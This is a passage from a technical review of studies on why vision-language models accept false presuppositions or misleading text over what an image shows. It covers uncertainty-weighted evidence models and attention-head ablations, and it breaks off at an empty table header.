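In this subset, every model recognizes present objects and rejects random absent ones more than 85 per cent of the time. Khayatan and colleagues state that this holds for both subsets, but Molmo rejects only 76.5 per cent of the random objects in the other subset. All models do worse with plausible absent objects, and worse still when the question presupposes that these objects are present. In that case LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the five models, almost always answers as if the object were there.

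Qwen2-VL-7B scores best on plausible absent objects, ahead of its successor, but it had an advantage because its own judgements helped decide which objects counted as absent. Even with that advantage, it is not ahead on the presupposition questions.

Khayatan and colleagues measure each drop against the average of the first two columns. The drop from "plausible absent" to "presupposed" is more informative, because both questions concern the same object and the difference gives a lower limit for PIH after a correct neutral answer. LLaVA-1.5 correctly says that the object is absent in 54.6 per cent of images but rejects the presupposition in only 6.3 per cent. In at least 48.3 per cent of images, it therefore answers the neutral question correctly but accepts the object when the other question presupposes it. These make up at least 88 per cent of the images for which it answered the neutral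 question correctly. The same calculation gives at least 52 per cent for Molmo, 36 for InternVL3.5, 32 for Qwen2-VL and 20 for Qwen2.5-VL. The true rates may be higher, because a model may have rejected some presuppositions in images where it got the neutral question wrong.

### Whether the prompt matters more than perception

Khayatan and colleagues conclude from these results that the models' hallucinations come mainly from textual instructions and learned expectations, and less from failures of perception. The comparison supports part of this conclusion, because a model that reports no cap in one answer and describes the cap's logo in another has not simply failed to detect that the cap is missing.

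But the two questions differ in more than the presupposition. "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" asks directly about existence, and "no" is one of its two possible answers. "What logo appears on the baseball cap?" asks for a detail, so the model has to say that there is no cap even though the question doesn't offer that answer. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) describes this as a different demand from judging whether an object exists. Some of the drop may therefore come from the open format. Two kinds of question that HalluScope doesn't include would help to separate the effects. One is a yes/no question with the same presupposition, such as "Is the logo on the batter's cap red?" The other is an open question without it, such as "What is the batter wearing on his head?"

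*PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks short questions such as whether an absent object is to the left or right of one that is in the image. Each question contains a false presupposition and offers two answers, both wrong. A model passes only if it points out that the object is absent or otherwise declines to make the comparison.

Scoring also differs, because a program can check a "yes" or "no", whereas GPT-5-mini grades the open answers in HalluScope. According to the printed instructions, it receives the answer and the name of the absent object, but not the question, and decides whether the answer indicates that the object is present. An answer that doesn't mention the object counts as a success. If a model replied only "Nike" to the question about the logo, it would probably pass, even though it had accepted that the cap was there. This leniency makes the models look better than they are, so it cannot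 explain the drop, but it can distort comparisons between models that write short answers and models that write full sentences.

Khayatan and colleagues also run CP-Bench, an earlier test with 750 true and 750 false presuppositions. Its grader is also given the question, and counts the object as accepted unless the answer denies it or declines to respond. Qwen2-VL-7B rejects 19 per cent of the false presuppositions there, compared with 58 per cent across the two HalluScope subsets, and LLaVA-1.5 rejects fewer than 1 per cent. The two tests use different questions and images, so grading may explain only part of the gap. The true presuppositions in CP-Bench are a useful control. Qwen2-VL-7B accepts 88 per cent of them, so it sometimes rejects objects that are there. The four HalluScope questions have no such control, and a model that rejected every presupposition would get a perfect score on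 the fourth.

The high percentages are also weaker evidence of reliable perception than they appear. A model can rule out a statue at a baseball game from a rough impression of the scene, but it needs finer visual detail to tell a cap from a helmet. Plausible absent objects may be harder partly because they resemble things that are present. HalluScope therefore gives good evidence that a presupposition adds errors, and adds many in LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, but it is still unclear how much of the remaining error is due to perception.

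### False presuppositions in newer models

*MMOOC* (2026) distinguishes false-entity premises, as in "What is the dog holding?" when there is no dog, from false-attribute premises, where the object exists but lacks the property, action or relation in the question. The colour task of Rudman and colleagues uses false-attribute premises. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divides false premises into three main types and thirteen subtypes according to the ability needed to notice them, and reports that current models still struggle with them.

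Ordinary training data may contribute to the problem. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) notes that every question in Vision-OPD-6K, a training set for visual questions, is about an object present in the image, so the model gets no training in checking whether an object is there. Three versions of Qwen3.5-9B trained on questions and answers describe a bicycle when the image shows a scooter, and oranges when it shows strawberries. A version trained to describe images corrects the mistake in the question in the same examples. These are selected examples without error rates, so they do little to test the explanation.

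The most recent commercial models still have trouble noticing that something expected is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests them on images edited to remove an essential part of an object. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy at recognizing whether the part is present falls from 98.3 per cent on the original images to 44.1 on the edited ones, GPT-5.2's from 93.2 to 57.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's from 94.9 to 75.4. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 118 images, which would give the edited-image scores a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The test corresponds to HalluScope's question about plausible absent objects, because models are asked directly whether the part is visible, in wording that does not presuppose it.

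Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FPCO-Dialog*, test how 20 commercial and open models respond to false premises. Each of the 1,080 images comes with a ten-question conversation that starts with correct descriptions, then repeatedly refers to something in the image by a false description. Some models correct the user much more often than others, and these differences persist. The rates also vary with the type of false premise. But no published comparison seems to show how many more errors the leading commercial models of 2026 make when a question contains a false presupposition than when it asks plainly about the same object.

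*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), a text-only study, gives some idea of what such a test might find. It measures factual accuracy at five levels of presupposition. From the weakest level to the strongest, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B falls from 70.6 to 54.5 per cent with medium reasoning, and by about as much with reasoning switched off. Qwen3-8B falls from 68.0 to 61.6 per cent without reasoning, but only from 68.2 to 67.3 per cent with it. Since reasoning protects only one of the two models, a newer model's ability to reason is not enough to predict how it will handle a false presupposition about an image.

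## How confidence in the image and strength of the text decide the answer

A model can answer the neutral question correctly without being sure of its count. Rudman and colleagues expected that the less sure a model was, the more likely it would be to accept a false number given in the prompt.

### Confidence before the false prompt

For each correctly counted image, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the true count N and the next five numbers under the baseline prompt. With up to four objects, N is highly probable and the higher numbers are not. From five objects upwards, N becomes less probable and its neighbouring numbers more so. This happens in all three models, at about the count where they stop correcting the prompt. It may also explain why Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro count six objects as accurately as three but follow false prompts far more often at six. Accuracy depends only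 on which number is most probable, so it can stay the same even as the next number gets closer in probability.

The researchers then correlated a "base probability" with whether the model followed the prompt on each sample, but they do not specify which probability they mean. The coefficient is 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. If they had used the probability of the true count, we would expect a negative correlation, since a model that is confident in the true count should follow the prompt less often. The positive coefficients suggest that they used the probability of the prompt's number, N+k, under the neutral question. On that reading, a model that gives "eight" a fairly high probability for a picture of seven objects is more likely to describe eight when the prompt says so.

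The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, is about 21 per cent for Janus-Pro, 14 per cent for Qwen2-VL and 1 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision. The base probability therefore barely helps predict which false prompts LLaVA-OneVision will follow, although its average behaviour changes at the same count as that of the other models.

These figures may understate the link. If the researchers used raw probabilities, the difference between one in a hundred and one in a hundred million would barely affect the correlation, though the two represent very different degrees of doubt. The figures may also overstate the link, because the number of objects affects both quantities. Crowded images produce less certain counts and more copying, which would create a positive correlation even if confidence made no difference among images with the same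 number of objects. The paper does not report correlations for each object count separately.

Showing that confidence affects a model's answer requires changing the confidence and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers have done this for a related problem, in which a passage of text and an image support different answers to the same question. Their work began as a dispute over whether models have a fixed preference for text or images.

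### "Blind faith in text"

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, March 2025) reported that vision-language models have a "blind faith in text". The study used 5,500 questions about everyday photographs (the VQAv2 dataset), scanned documents (DocVQA), mathematical figures (MathVista) and the brands of web pages. For a given image and question, GPT-4o wrote two similar descriptions, one leading to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. In the brand task, the text was the page's HTML code, into which a phishing site can insert a false brand name. A sentence before the text warned the model that the text might contain errors.

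Each model answered from the image alone, from the text alone and from both together. Where the image-only and text-only answers differed, the researchers counted the joint answers that matched one of them. The text preference ratio is the share of these that matched the text-only answer. The table shows this ratio for the misleading texts.

| Model | Photographs (%) | Documents (%) | Mathematics (%) | Brands (%) |
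|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4 | 52.1 | 80.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| Phi3.5 | 74.1 | 40.5 | 80.2 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 67.6 | 82.7 | 67.6 | 23.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 74.4 | 86.8 | 80.8 | 40.7 |
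| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that open models are more biased towards text than proprietary ones. On photographs, this bias averages 65 per cent for the six open models and 43 per cent for the four proprietary ones. But the two full-size proprietary models differ widely from their cheaper versions. Claude Haiku follows the misleading text on photographs more often than every open model except the smallest LLaVA-NeXT, while the open Qwen2-VL-7B comes close to GPT-4o. All of these models had successors long before 2026, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

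The ratio also leaves out answers that neither the image nor the text had produced alone. Misleading text lowers Qwen2-VL's accuracy on photographs from 85.5 to 50.8 per cent, which is more than a text preference of 29 per cent could cause, so some of the drop must come from these answers.

"Blind" implies that a model cannot tell good text from bad, and some of the results support this. In conflicts on photographs, Claude Haiku follows the text 87 per cent of the time when the text is right and 83 per cent when it is wrong. Qwen2-VL follows wrong text more often (29 per cent) than correct text (13 per cent). Telling the models which source to use has little effect. Qwen2-VL's average ratio is 16.8 per cent when instructed to focus on the text and 14.2 per cent when instructed to focus on the image. Placing the text before the image strengthens the bias in Phi3.5, the only model tested with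 both orders.

Deng and colleagues suggest that vision-language models favor text because most of them start from a language model trained on far more text than images. They support this with an upper limit on the expected error, in which the term for image-and-text data grows as pure text makes up more of the training set. A higher upper limit does not show that the actual error is higher, or that a model with a higher error on images will prefer text when the two conflict.

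Another of their analyses suggests that models don't follow the text blindly. It sorted the conflicts by how certain a model was of its answer from each source alone. Models tended to follow the text when they were certain of the text and uncertain of the image, and the image in the reverse case. When they were uncertain of both, they often gave an answer that matched neither.

### Models that favour the image

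In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (July 2025), Hua, Yun and Pavlick challenged the general claim. They paired a picture with a false caption, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked the model either what was in the image or what the caption said. The model picked from five options that included both labels. Deng and colleagues asked only about the image, so they could see whether the text affected answers about the image, but not whether the image affected answers about the text.

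Four models of about 7 billion parameters were tested this way on five datasets, and almost all became less accurate when the image and caption disagreed. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost much more accuracy on questions about the caption than on questions about the image, because they tended to report what the image showed even when asked what the caption said. Hua and colleagues call this a blind faith in the image.

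Qwen2.5-VL shows no constant preference, as its accuracy on conflicting pairs makes clear.

| Dataset | Asked about the image (%) | Asked about the caption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (photographs) | 91.7 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet100 (photographs) | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| CUB-Color (colours of birds) | 59.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures) | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures) | 31.4 | 98.4 |

On ordinary photographs, the model reports the content of the image or the caption, whichever the question asks for. On the CIFAR datasets, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, it mostly fails to report what the image shows. This may be because such a small image provides little information to weigh against a clear caption, but Hua and colleagues did not measure the model's confidence.

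The researchers examined the models' internal vectors. Simple classifiers could recover both the image label and the caption label from these vectors, and could also tell whether image and caption agreed, so the vectors encoded the conflict. The researchers then grouped the vectors by similarity and measured how closely the groups matched the image labels and the caption labels. Across all models, datasets and questions, the difference between these two measures correlated with accuracy at 0.94. This correlation describes the outcome more than it explains it, because the researchers took the vectors from the last layer, which feeds directly into the answer. They also ran a causal test by altering individual attention heads.

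LLaVA-OneVision favours the image here, but it mostly followed the text in the Frisbee experiment and almost always repeated the prompt's false colour. A single fixed preference cannot explain all three results. The texts range from a short caption to a passage of argument, and the questions also differ greatly.

### Relative uncertainty

In *When Modalities Conflict* (November 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to resolve the dispute. They argue that the ratio of text answers to image answers mixes the model's confidence in each source in a particular case with its preference between them when it is equally confident in both.

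To vary the first, they drew 400 groups of pictures of coloured shapes. Each group has 14 images of increasing difficulty and three texts that all imply the same wrong colour. The easiest image might show a single red square, while in harder ones the square is smaller, partly covered or surrounded by other shapes. An easy text describes the square as blue, and a hard one describes it as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, which the model has to know are blue.

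They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's answer,

$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y),$$

where p(y) is the probability of each possible next token y. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The researchers compute it once from the text and question, and once from the image and question. The relative uncertainty is then

$$\Delta H_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{2\,(H_{\mathrm{text}}-H_{\mathrm{image}})}{H_{\mathrm{text}}+H_{\mathrm{image}}}.$$

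Relative uncertainty runs from −2 to 2, and a negative value means that the model is surer of the text than of the image. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the average image entropy rises from about 0.25 on the easiest images to more than 1.5 on the hardest. If the entropy for a text is 0.5, the relative uncertainty is about 0.67 with the easiest images and about −1.0 with the hardest, so the model goes from being surer of the image to being surer of the text.

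All six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, follow the text less often as its relative uncertainty increases. They differ in what Zhang, Wang and colleagues call the balance point, the relative uncertainty at which a model follows each source half the time. The researchers treat this point as the model's inherent preference. It is close to zero or above for the LLaVA models, which are neutral or lean slightly toward the text. It is below zero for the Qwen models, which favor the image unless the text is clearly less uncertain than the image.

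Ranking models by balance point can reverse a ranking based on simple ratios. On this dataset, Qwen2-VL follows the image more often than its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, but more of the images are also easier for it than the texts, which raises its ratio. Qwen2.5-VL has the lower balance point, so it follows the image even when the text is much easier.

Relative uncertainty has the weakness that it ignores how large the two entropies are. It is 1.0 for entropies of 0.03 and 0.01, where the model is practically certain of both answers, and also 1.0 for entropies of 1.5 and 0.5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues split their data into cases of high and low total entropy. The curve falls in both halves, but the balance point is closer to zero when the entropies are high, so the supposedly inherent preference depends somewhat on the level of uncertainty.

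They also tracked the conflict through the network by converting the vector at each layer into a provisional answer. This answer switches between the image's colour and the text's colour more often near the balance point, where LLaVA-1.6-7B averages 1.43 switches, compared with 0.71 elsewhere. When the text gives a colour for a different shape, so that nothing conflicts, LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 0.35. The switching accompanies close decisions, but this experiment doesn't show that it causes them.

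### Adding up the evidence

Entropy measures how unsure a model is, but not which answers it is choosing between. If the conflict is between red and blue, an answer split between "blue" and "purple" can have the same entropy as one split between "red" and "orange". *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, October 2026) compares only the two answers in conflict. It borrows a model of human perception in which people combine what they see, hear and touch according to how reliable each sense is.

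Let q be the question, t the passage of text and v the image. The text supports the answer a_T and the image supports a_V. The quantity to predict is the log-odds between the two answers when the model has both sources:

$$s_J=\log P(a_T\mid q,t,v)-\log P(a_V\mid q,t,v).$$

A positive s_J means that the model prefers the text's answer, and zero means a tie. Bayes' rule splits s_J into the evidence and a prior, the preference that the model has before it gets any evidence:

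$$s_J=\big[\log P(t,v\mid a_T,q)-\log P(t,v\mid a_V,q)\big]+\pi_0,$$

$$\pi_0=\log P(a_T\mid q)-\log P(a_V\mid q).$$

Barua and colleagues now assume that, once the answer is fixed, the text and the image are independent pieces of evidence. The probability of both together is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$s_J=e_T+e_V+\pi_0,$$

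$$e_T=\log P(t\mid a_T,q)-\log P(t\mid a_V,q),\qquad e_V=\log P(v\mid a_T,q)-\log P(v\mid a_V,q).$$

Here e_T is the strength of the text's evidence and is normally positive. The image's evidence, e_V, is normally negative because it favours the other answer. A model does not directly output the probability of a passage or an image given an answer, but one can measure its preference between the two answers with only the text (s_T) or only the image (s_V). By Bayes' rule, each of these equals the evidence from that source plus the prior, so

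$$e_T=s_T-\pi_0,\qquad e_V=s_V-\pi_0.$$

A model may still give one source more weight than the other when it has both. The final version therefore multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight:

$$s_J=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0.$$

The weights β_T and β_V are the same for all examples in a dataset, while the evidence varies by example. The ratio β_T/β_V is the integration bias. The model gives more weight to the text when this ratio is above 1 and to the image when it is below 1.

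Measuring the terms requires four prompts with the same two candidate answers. The question alone gives π_0, the question with the text gives s_T, the question with the image gives s_V, and all three together give s_J. For each prompt, the researchers compute the average log-probability of each answer's tokens and subtract the average for a_V from the average for a_T. Averaging avoids penalizing longer answers, but the resulting scores only approximate the log-odds in the derivation.

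### Testing the rule on degraded text and images

The test set has 2,765 examples: 1,000 each from VQAv2 and DocVQA, and 765 from RealworldQA, a set of photographs of real scenes. Most of the misleading passages come from Deng and colleagues. In one example, the passage describes an overcast gray sky while the photograph shows a blue one. The models are Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

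Barua and colleagues blur each image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels, and replace words in each passage with random ones at six levels, from none of the words to all of them. Combining the two gives 36 versions of each example. Blurring the image shifts the models towards the text's answer, and replacing words shifts them towards the image's. On documents, even the mildest blur moves Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's, probably because it makes small print illegible.

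The researchers fit the two weights on the 11 versions in which at most one source is damaged. They then predict s_J in the other 25, in which both are damaged, for examples not used in the fit. They also try simpler rules and more flexible ones. The table gives R², the share of the variation in s_J that each rule predicts, averaged over the three datasets.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
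|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source alone | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
| Add both, each with weight 1 | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Add both, with fitted weights | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |
| Same, plus an interaction between the sources | 0.851 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.860 |
| Fitted weights, a free weight on the prior and a constant | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.690 | 0.866 |

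The poor result in the first row suggests that the models blend the two sources instead of using only the one with higher confidence. Fitted weights work considerably better than equal weights. Adding an interaction term, which lets the text's influence depend on what the image shows, improves practically nothing. This is surprising because the network's attention heads can mix image and text at every layer.

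To test whether the rule also holds when evidence weakens in ways other than blur and scrambled words, Barua and colleagues black out random pixels and rewrite the passages to support the answer less while remaining fluent. In one passage, the brand name Rossignol is "clearly visible" on a pair of skis, but a later version mentions only French winter sports gear. The old weights, applied to freshly measured evidence, reach an R² between 0.683 and 0.852, which for every model is within 0.021 of the R² from newly fitted weights.

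The rule fits Gemma3-4B least well, and this model's scores are also the hardest to measure. It is so sensitive to the form of an answer that it may write "No" while giving lowercase "no" almost no probability. To get usable scores, the researchers had to start its answers with a fixed phrase such as "The answer is". For three larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, R² is between 0.763 and 0.865, so the rule holds somewhat beyond the smallest models.

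### Why text can win although the image has more weight

On undamaged inputs, the average evidence from the text is 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as that from the image, for all four models on every dataset. The passage states its answer, whereas the model has to work out the image's answer. Qwen3.5-4B has an integration bias below 1 on all three datasets, so it gives images more weight than text. Multiplying this bias by the evidence ratio gives the ratio of the text's weighted contribution to the image's.

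| Qwen3.5-4B, undamaged inputs | DocVQA | VQAv2 | RealworldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ratio, text to image | 1.44 | 2.03 | 2.88 |
| Integration bias, β_T/β_V | 0.661 | 0.563 | 0.675 |
| Ratio of weighted contributions | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.94 |

On RealworldQA, the text contributes almost twice as much as the image, although a unit of text evidence has only about two-thirds the weight of a unit of image evidence. On DocVQA, the image contributes slightly more. The model's actual preferences follow the same pattern, with a lean towards the text on RealworldQA and towards the image on DocVQA.

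This product leaves out the prior, which matters when the contributions are close. For DocVQA, the average weighted contributions are 2.36 from the text and −2.48 from the image. The average prior is 0.17 in favour of the text's answer, which brings the sum to about 0.05, barely favouring the text. For RealworldQA, the prior is −0.10 and the sum is about 1.00, which still clearly favours the text. Qwen3.5-4B also seems to give its prior less weight than Bayes' rule requires. When the researchers fitted this weight to the data, it was between 0.53 and 0.66 instead of 1.

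Barua and colleagues conclude that "blind faith in text" results largely from stronger textual evidence. Their measurements support this for the passages they tested, but they measure evidence as the model reads it. From the image alone, the models prefer the annotated answer in only 69 to 91 per cent of examples, compared with 92 to 96 per cent for the text. Examples where a model misreads the image or the annotation is wrong lower the average image evidence, so poor perception can look like weak evidence.

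The weights are also less certain than the predictions. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RealworldQA, the integration bias is 1.44 when the researchers fit individual examples and 1.09 when they fit averages over examples. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash lean towards the image under both methods. Qwen2.5-VL clearly prefers images in the experiment with coloured shapes, but here its 3-billion-parameter version favours text on two datasets and its 7-billion-parameter version is close to neutral. The two studies use different images and measures, and an "inherent preference" found in one evidently does not always appear in the other.

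### Applying the rule to the waterlily prompt

The additive rule fits the counting results well, although neither of these accounts comes from experiments on prompt-induced hallucination (PIH). Let a_T be the prompt's number, N+k, and a_V the true count, N. The preference from the image alone, s_V, is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of N+k to the probability of N. Rudman and colleagues recorded both probabilities under the neutral question.

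Suppose that a model shown a picture of three flowers gives "three" a probability of 95 per cent and "four" 3 per cent, so s_V is about −3.5. For a picture of seven flowers, it gives "seven" 45 per cent and "eight" 30 per cent, so s_V is about −0.4. If both weights are 1, s_J is e_T + s_V. A prompt that contributes 2 then gives an s_J of −1.5 for three flowers, so the model keeps its own count, and 1.6 for seven, so it copies the prompt's number. These invented probabilities show how the same wording could change the answer when there are many objects but not when there are few. They also suggest why, at low counts, the models mostly copy numbers that are only one too high, since the next number up is usually a more plausible miscount than a number five higher.

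The rule also allows a model to answer 59 for a picture of nine cats, even though the image makes 59 extremely improbable. That number was already improbable before the model saw anything, so a text that names it counts as strong evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior is −7, the image alone gives −12 and the text alone gives 6. The text's evidence is then 6 + 7 = 13, the image's is −12 + 7 = −5, and the total is 13 − 5 − 7 = 1, so 59 narrowly wins. This calculation doesn't show that the rule is the reason for the model's answer.

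Applying the results for passages to PIH prompts remains an inference, because Barua and colleagues score two short answers to a neutral question, whereas PIH appears in free descriptions. A multiple-choice check narrows this gap slightly. After reasoning freely, the four models chose the answer indicated by s_J in 75–82 per cent of the cases where their choice did not depend on option order. Agreement rose to 82–94 per cent when s_J was far from zero.

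The text also differs in kind. A passage about a gray sky is a claim that a model can weigh against a photograph. "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" contains a claim but is also an instruction, and the rule has no term for instructions. Measuring e_T would be awkward too, because a model given the prompt without the image may write about four waterlilies just to follow the instruction.

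## Finding the attention heads that carry the prompt's number

The additive rule predicts when the model will follow the text over the image, but not where in the network the copying happens. To find out, Rudman and colleagues switch off one attention head at a time, give the model the false prompt again and check whether it now reports the true count. If switching off a head often corrects the count, that head may help carry the prompt's number to the answer.

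### Replacing a head's output with an average

Rudman and colleagues use a form of mean ablation. Suppose that the input has T tokens and that head h in layer l produces the vector H_t at token position t. They average these vectors over all positions and put the average back at every position:

$$\mu^{(l,h)}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t^{(l,h)},\qquad \tilde H_t^{(l,h)}=\mu^{(l,h)}\quad\text{for every } t.$$

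The head still adds a vector at every position, but the vector is always the same, so the head can no longer pass on information specific to one word or one part of the image.

In an invented example, the input has three tokens and a head's output has two entries. The first entry represents "the number is four", and the second represents something unrelated.

| Token | Original output | After mean ablation | After zero ablation |
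|---|---|---|---|
| Image token | (0, 3) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| "four" | (6, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| "flowers" | (0, 3) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

The first entries sum to 6, as do the second entries, so the average is (2, 2). After the ablation, this head's output no longer gives later layers the number's position, but a trace of the number remains, spread evenly over the three positions. With 750 tokens instead of three, and no other token producing the signal, that trace would be 6/750, or 0.008, at each position.

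Other studies usually average over many prompts instead. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes mean ablation as replacing a head's output with its average over a dataset, which is less likely than zero ablation to produce values that never occur in the network's normal use. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses 20,000 samples to compute a separate average for each token position. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) recommends reference prompts that match the tested ones in position and template.

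The difference is easiest to see if one splits a head's output for prompt x at position t into two parts:

$$H_t(x)=\mu_t+\delta_t(x).$$

Here μ_t is the head's average output at that position across prompts, and δ_t(x) is what this particular prompt adds. Averaging over prompts removes δ_t(x) and keeps μ_t, while zero ablation removes both. The method of Rudman and colleagues keeps the head's average output over positions in the current prompt but removes every difference between positions, including those unrelated to the false number. For example, it removes any consistent difference between a head's output at the last word of a prompt and its output at an image token.

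The average is also taken mostly over image positions, which make up more than nine-tenths of it in LLaVA-OneVision because the picture takes up far more tokens than the prompt. At the word "four", the ablation therefore replaces the head's output with something close to its typical output for an image token. This could affect the result, because the intervention adds image-like content to the text positions as well as removing the number. Repeating the search with zeros, or with an average over text positions only, would separate the two effects.

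Rudman and colleagues state that their method preserves the overall magnitude of the head's activity. The method preserves the average vector, but not necessarily the lengths of the individual vectors. In the example, the output at "four" shrinks from a length of 6 to about 2.8, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel in the average.

The formula also doesn't specify what happens while the model generates its answer. Software for these models usually processes the whole prompt once and then only the newest token at each step. If the researchers' program averages over whatever tokens it is processing, T is 1 during generation, and the average equals the head's own output. The head would be off while the model processes the prompt but on while it generates the answer. A program that stores the average from the prompt, or reprocesses all tokens at every step, would keep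 the head off throughout.

### Ranking single heads

Each head's success rate is the share of copied numbers that ablating the head corrects. An answer counts as corrected only if it matched the prompt's number before the ablation and matches the true count afterwards. If an image shows seven objects and the answer changes from "eight" to "five", it does not count as corrected.

This search takes one evaluation per head. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision each have 784 heads (28 layers of 28), and each evaluation covers hundreds of answers. Rudman and colleagues report 200 to 300 hours of computing on a single graphics card for the whole study. The ten highest-ranked heads in each model are listed below, with their success rates in per cent.

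| Rank | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0H3, 48.99 | L0H3, 38.90 | L0H20, 31.18 |
| 2 | L0H6, 37.92 | L0H6, 26.89 | L1H7, 27.96 |
| 3 | L0H26, 30.20 | L11H15, 16.71 | L14H27, 17.74 |
| 4 | L11H15, 27.85 | L0H11, 8.09 | L12H9, 17.47 |
| 5 | L0H23, 27.52 | L15H8, 7.57 | L11H18, 15.59 |
| 6 | L0H24, 21.48 | L14H13, 7.05 | L13H2, 13.98 |
| 7 | L0H15, 20.81 | L0H10, 6.79 | L0H24, 13.44 |
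| 8 | L14H9, 17.79 | L7H3, 6.53 | L14H28, 13.17 |
| 9 | L0H11, 16.78 | L0H24, 6.01 | L8H11, 12.90 |
| 10 | L17H22, 15.10 | L8H13, 5.48 | L8H3, 12.63 |

In LLaVA-OneVision, switching off a single head out of 784 corrects almost half of the copied numbers. Qwen2-VL has three heads that stand out, followed by many weak ones. In Janus-Pro, the scores fall more gradually after the first two heads.

The paper does not give the number of answers behind these percentages, but it can be worked out from them. All ten figures for LLaVA-OneVision correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 298, so L0H3's score is 146 out of 298. The totals are 383 for Qwen2-VL and 372 for Janus-Pro. These totals are smaller than the counting experiment should have produced, since LLaVA-OneVision's average prompt match of 42.58 per cent corresponds to more than 700 copied answers over five offsets. The researchers probably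 ran the search on only some of the prompts.

The top of each ranking is reliable, but the lower places are uncertain. In Qwen2-VL, the fourth- and tenth-ranked heads differ by only ten answers out of 383, so another sample of images could easily reorder the lower-ranked heads or bring in others.

### Switching off several heads together

Rudman and colleagues then ablate the leading 1, 3, 5 or 10 heads at the same time and measure the success rate again.

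| Model | 1 head (%) | 3 heads (%) | 5 heads (%) | 10 heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 48.99 | 72.35 | 73.68 | 83.08 |
| Janus-Pro | 31.18 | 65.06 | 73.19 | 77.91 |
| Qwen2-VL | 38.90 | 67.14 | 66.86 | 3.43 |

They choose the group size that works best for each model, which is ten heads for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro and three for Qwen2-VL. In the first two models, three heads achieve more than four-fifths of the effect of ten.

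Comparing the effects of turning off one head and three gives some indication of how the heads divide the work. In LLaVA-OneVision, turning off each of the three leading heads alone leaves 51, 62 and 70 per cent of the errors in place. If these effects were independent, turning off all three heads would leave about 22 per cent of the errors and correct 78 per cent, but the actual figure is 72. The same calculation gives 63 per cent for Qwen2-VL and 59 for Janus-Pro, where the actual figures are a little higher, at 67 and 65. Some answers in these two models thus appear to change only when two or more heads are off, as one would expect if several heads can carry the same number.

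Ranking heads one at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination. If either of two heads is enough to carry the number, switching off one changes nothing, so both get low scores even though the pair matters. Testing every group of three would avoid this, but 784 heads form about 80 million such groups. The published lists are therefore good sets of heads for reducing the error, but they may be incomplete.

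Qwen2-VL's performance collapses somewhere between the removal of the sixth head and the tenth. Its group percentages are consistent with a total of 350 answers, of which removing three heads corrects 235, removing five corrects 234 and removing ten corrects only 12. Removing any one of the five additional heads alone does no harm and corrects between 5 and 7 per cent of the errors. The number of heads removed from layer 0 cannot explain the collapse either, because the group of ten includes five heads from that layer in Qwen2-VL and seven in LLaVA-OneVision, which works better without them.

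Rudman and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL relies on a few specialized heads and that removing more interferes with its general ability to write. The success rate cannot confirm this, because it falls to nearly zero whether the model returns to copying the prompt, gives a third number or writes nonsense. Adding the last five heads to the set removed, one at a time, and reading the answers would show which combination causes the failure. Until someone does this, the result is mainly a reason not to assume that these heads are dispensable, since adding only weak heads to the set can ruin the outcome.

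### Effect on the counting answers

The success rate covers only answers that were initially wrong. The next table covers all answers to the false prompts, before and after the researchers switch off the chosen group of heads. The last two columns are estimates based on the paper's separate table of answers that contain a number.

| Model | Prompt's number (%) | True count (%) | Another number (%) | No number (%) |
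|---|---|---|---|---|
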